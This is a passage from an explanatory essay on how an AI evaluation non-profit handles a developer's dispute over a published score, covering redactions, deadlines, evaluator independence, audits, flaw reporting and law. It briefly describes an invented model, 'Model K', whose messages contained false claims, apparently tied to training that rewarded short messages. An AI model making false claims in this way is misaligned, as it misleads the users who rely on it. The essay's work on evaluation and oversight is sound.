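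The non-profit has full editorial control, so the company has no right to a milder word than "alarming". The non-profit should still consider the complaint, because a word can imply a claim that the data don't support. It can keep the word if it would have called 20.5% alarming had it found that figure first. If it does change the word, it should list that change separately from the new score. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the milder wording came from the data or from the company.

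### Redacting the formula

The letter allows companies to redact a report before publication, but only in a "time-limited" process and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. These interests do not include a company's reputation. The non-profit can therefore ask the company to mark the exact passage, name the interest at stake and explain what harm publication would do. The non-profit should also check whether the formula is already public.

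Government advice on withholding information focuses on information that could be dangerous. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart favors withholding details such as test data on biological or cyber threats and insights into how to get around safeguards. The training formula has no obvious use as a weapon, so the company's claim rests on the formula's commercial value.

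That claim is plausible, but rivals would gain much less from knowing only that the company rewarded short messages, and readers need that fact to understand the report's explanation. The non-profit should publish the fact and redact the formula. It should also say that its explanation now rests partly on evidence readers can't see.

Redactions can be minor. Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed what the organisation had redacted from its evaluation of GPT-5: some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can use such a list to judge roughly how much is missing.

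METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is much harder to judge. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

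Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

Both reasons fit the letter's list, one under intellectual property and the other under public safety. The letter would probably have ruled out redactions made only to avoid embarrassment, but it might not have prevented these. It limits the reasons a company can give but not how much the company can remove, and it doesn't specify who decides which interests are "critical". Its time limit applies only to the process of redacting. A secret formula may be worthless to rivals after two years, so an evaluator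 could also ask for a date on which the company will release the text or explain why it can't.

METR told readers how much depended on the evidence it had to leave out. According to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings relied significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR still concluded that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. That is uncomfortable for such an important study, but much better than letting readers assume they have seen all the evidence.

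### Showing the disagreement

After the recheck, the company still disputes the six messages on its list that the reviewers counted as false claims. If the company is right about all six, the total falls from 82 to 76, or 19%. The non-profit can publish this figure beside its own 20.5%, so readers can see that the remaining dispute changes the result by at most 1.5 percentage points and doesn't threaten the main claim. It should also link to the company's reply at the top of the report.

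An evaluator can help readers by explaining why two figures differ. Infobae notes that Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speedup of 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that were not yet on sale. Without this explanation, readers might have taken the gap for a mistake or a deception.

METR also disagreed with a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. After reading the public and private versions, it said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis. An evaluator that finds a developer's report misleading is in the same position as the company in the invented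 example, and should likewise identify the passage and give as much evidence as it can.

### Deadlines and the public record

The open letter sets no time limit for a company's review. In computer security, software makers commonly get 45 or 90 days to repair a flaw before whoever found it makes it public. A company needs far less time if it only has to read a corrected score.

| Day | What happens |
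|---|---|
| 0 | The non-profit logs the letter, covers the formula and asks for evidence on each complaint |
| 2 | It reads five of the listed messages and posts a warning |
| 3 to 13 | Two reviewers regrade all 400 messages |
| 14 | The outside reviewer decides, and the company receives the draft correction |
| 19 | The company's time to comment on facts and confidential details ends |
| 20 | The non-profit publishes the correction, with the company's reply if it has sent one |

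If the company has not replied by day 19, the non-profit publishes anyway, because extending the deadline until the company agrees would give the company a veto.

The correction could read:

> We have changed the share of false claims from 24% (96 of 400) to 20.5% (82 of 400). The developer asked us to withdraw this report and listed 30 grading errors. We confirmed 24 of them and also found ten false claims that we had missed. The developer still disputes the other six gradings, and accepting its view would lower the share to 19%. We removed a training formula as a trade secret, so readers can no longer fully check our explanation of the cause. The developer also objected to the word "alarming", which we have kept.

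*Audit Cards* (2025), which is based on 28 earlier works, proposes adding six kinds of context to an evaluation: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covers, its methods, the auditor's access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. A request to withdraw the report belongs under the integrity of the process, even if the evaluator refuses it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* has a shorter minimum list, which includes the purpose of the measurement, the model's settings, the limits on interpretation and any potential conflicts of interest.

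The old version should stay online with its original score and a link to the new one, but the non-profit has to redact the formula there too. It can give the full original to someone both sides trust, such as a law firm or a university archive, so that an investigator can later check what the non-profit redacted.

### AEF-1 and the people who decide

This procedure assumes that the people running it are independent. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independence, AEF-1, which METR and others have begun to use. According to the clauses that its critic Joe Bak-Coleman quotes, the company under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor.

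Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, first attacks the independence of the forum's members. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support many evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs, and answers that the structure still gives the public reason for doubt, whatever the individuals intend. He compares it to a charity tied to oil companies paying for inspections of the oil industry.

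People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) then listed what he considers its loopholes. The checklist's employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses someone who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer. By contrast, the journal PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

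Bak-Coleman's most telling example comes from METR's study of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, he writes, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway. This is to METR's credit, but the example still supports his complaint, because a less open evaluator could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning the talks.

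Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 would let a company's competitor control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares the competitor held. He notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor, but says no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also argues that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that the standard cannot deal with the hope of future access. In an invented example, an evaluator whose sister works for the company gives it a favorable report, partly because he wants to be invited back, and then takes a job there. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this.

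The non-profit could easily close the employment loophole by asking everyone who handles the company's letter about jobs, consulting and offers in the past four years, and excluding anyone who is currently negotiating with the company. Banning all former employees would lose useful expertise, because people who have trained large models are often the best at noticing when a company's explanation is wrong. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise that American heart associations use for medical guidelines, in which an expert with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

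Donors are a harder problem because one with shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring results, while one who gives out of fear of AI may prefer alarming ones. Disclosure won't show readers which motive is stronger, but it takes little effort. The question about future access has no good answer as long as companies choose their own evaluators. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest when factories could no longer choose them, though the trial also made other changes.

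### Auditors and flaw reports

The non-profit may not be able to check some of the company's claims, such as whether the formula is secret or whether the company gives it to business partners. An auditor with wider access could find out. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI, a non-profit he co-founded, aims to make such audits universal.

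The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is more cautious. It says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise, but it recommends them "where appropriate". If the developer decides when an audit is appropriate, it can avoid one during a dispute.

Audits also need funding that doesn't depend on the audited company's approval. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for creating trusted institutions before the first disaster.

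If other evaluators use the same grading program, their results may contain the same errors, and correcting one report doesn't warn them. Software security has established channels for reporting such flaws, and speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* wanted AI evaluation to develop standard practices and legal protection for testers too. With coordinated flaw reporting, the non-profit would file one report stating the program's version, the kind of message it misreads and how to reproduce the error. A coordinator would send the report to everyone affected and set a publication date. An evaluator could use the same channel to warn other developers whose models share a flaw with Model K.

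### What the law requires

Most of this procedure is voluntary. The main legal duties fall on developers and concern their own safety documents, so they don't cover how a small non-profit should correct a score.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation up to date. Developers can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help show that they comply. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and updates it if there is reason to believe that its case for accepting those risks has been seriously undermined. A large scoring error in a dangerous-capability test could have that effect. This comes close to a duty to correct, but the duty is to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

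The European Commission can also examine models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the draft rules, says they would let the Commission access a model's internal parameters and the systems that host it, and give it every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission could then check claims that an outside evaluator has to take on trust.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, so an inflated score on a software repair test would not normally count. If a developer publishes a reassuring result from a bioweapons test and later learns that the test misgraded the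 answers, the good-faith exception may protect the original statement but would hardly protect the developer if it repeated the result. A court would have to decide whether leaving the page online counts as making the statement.

The same law lets developers redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Evaluators could voluntarily adopt this rule for their own reports.

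California added two laws about evaluators in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal requirement makes it harder for a company to respond to criticism by going without an outside evaluator, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will be strict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

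### What the procedure costs

In the example, readers see a wrong score for 20 days after the company's letter, though with a warning from the second day. A company could prolong this by sending a new complaint each week. The non-profit can ask the company to report all known errors at once, and leave any reported later for the next revision unless they would overturn the main claim.

More people also see confidential material, because the two new reviewers and the outside reviewer each need some of it. All three have to sign the confidentiality agreement, and they can grade the messages without seeing the formula. In a project supported by Google, the British defense think tank RUSI (2026) has mapped the security risks of different levels of access and proposed shared terms for those levels. This work could help the non-profit give each reviewer only the access the task requires.

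The company may also decide not to invite the non-profit again, and it doesn't have to say why. Logging the sentence about future evaluators won't prevent that, but it would let the non-profit show the sequence of events if no invitation comes. Publishing the sentence immediately seems unwise, because it may have been innocent, and companies that expect public embarrassment may stop reporting real errors. The public correction should therefore credit the company for the 24 errors it found.

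The non-profit may also be tempted to defend its mistake. Refusing a powerful company looks principled, and its supporters may applaud even when the company is right. In this case, the non-profit could have quoted the threat in the letter, kept its 24% figure and won sympathy. Using an outside reviewer and publishing the reasons for every refusal make that harder. If the non-profit also releases the messages it doesn't need for future tests, anyone who suspects that it is protecting its reputation can regrade them.
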